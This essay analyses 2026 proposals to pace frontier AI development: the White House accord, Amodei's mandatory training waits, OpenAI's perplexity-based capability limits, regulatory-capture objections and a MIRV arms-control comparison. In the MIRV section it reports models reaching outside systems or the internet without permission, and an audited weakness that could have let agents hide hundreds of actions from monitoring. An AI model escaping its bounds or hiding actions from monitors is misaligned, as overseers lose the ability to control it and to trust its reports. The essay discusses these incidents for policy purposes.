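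On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police". The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei thinks the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Such measures could make a company's promises easier to trust but do not oblige anyone to slow down.

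Amodei's November essay proposed a law that would let regulators stop a company from training or releasing a model if it had passed a certain level of ability without matching safeguards. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help improve later ones. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety and security work.

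A simple example shows why. Suppose that a company needs the help of each model to build the next, and that it cannot start until the wait is over. The number of new models it can build in a year is then:

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |

At roughly today's pace, the 14-day wait slows the company only a little. If AI cut the time needed to build a model to 10 days, the same wait would more than halve the number of new models, and the longer wait would cut it by nearly nine-tenths. In practice the effect would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models while it waited.

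A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as developers proved that their safeguards worked, starting with the ability to monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

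Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, UA.News reported. One likely difference is how they divide up the text. Suppose a model gives each correct word a probability of 1 in 16, so its perplexity per word is 16. If another laboratory's model splits every word into two pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of 1 in 4, it is equally good, because 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But its perplexity per piece is 4. A limit on perplexity would therefore mean little until the companies agreed on one way to measure it.

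### Opponents and their reasons

Trump was sceptical of the September appeal, and AP reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had also unsettled some of their start-up customers.

Amodei opposes a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include his hopes for medicine, his worry about authoritarian states, and his belief that companies can build powerful AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause if every country and company joined it. If so, thezvi argues, Amodei's real objection is that rivals would not stop. Otherwise, Amodei needs to show that AI companies can build the technology safely, and thezvi finds no such argument in Amodei's essay.

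Others suspect that the companies want rules in order to hurt competitors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Tech Trenches argues that testing, resident evaluators and long waits are a small burden for a company that has just raised $81 billion but a heavy one for a laboratory trying to catch up. It also cites a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only to prevent more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic policy official then said the company would revise the part that overrode state laws, and Amodei now wants states to be free to go further than Congress.

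The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the accusation. According to UA.News, he says companies usually capture their regulators slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while people are arguing about AI in public and are already wary of the industry. The leaked draft is some evidence for the critics, because it was much weaker than the law Amodei later described. But a leading company could benefit from a rule that also made everyone safer.

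In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic wants to slow the race but is winning it. In 1970, when the United States was ahead on MIRVs, Soviet negotiators had a similar reason to dislike a ban on testing them.

### The MIRV comparison

The best time to stop MIRV was before the first test flights in August 1968, but no American official postponed them even for a few months. AI companies have no single moment like that, because they keep training new models and can hold back any of them. Even so, three of the seven cases in 2026 came late, after a model had got into outside systems or onto the internet without permission. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave it no warning of behaviour this serious. Its decisions to withhold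 Mythos and to delay pre-training came earlier.

Rivals have matched some of this restraint. OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, whereas in 1968 and 1969 neither superpower would raise the subject of MIRVs with the other. Both companies slowed down in August, though each was dealing with its own incidents. In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, Semafor reported, but in November it delayed its training run without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI responded with a proposal, and there was no mention of a matching delay in that day's reports. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

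Verification is harder for AI than it was for missiles, because training runs take place inside data centres, while American and Soviet ships could watch missile tests from the open sea. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company has begun to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, which gives outsiders a rough view of its progress, though it takes the measurements itself.

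The companies have allowed more inspection than either superpower was likely to accept in 1970. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, Tech Trenches writes, but the company blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Thezvi says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

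Inspectors may also miss a problem even when they are warned about it. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Nobody can force an AI company to keep a promise to pause. No court could have enforced a ban on MIRVs either, but each superpower could have watched for missile tests and resumed its own if the other cheated. The threat to resume works badly between AI companies because they cannot see one another's training runs. OpenAI's November proposal does not explain what role governments would play or how a company that broke the rules would be punished. Amodei wants a government agency with the power to block models, and Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for new restrictions. But Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay names no bill or congressional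 sponsor for the speed limit.
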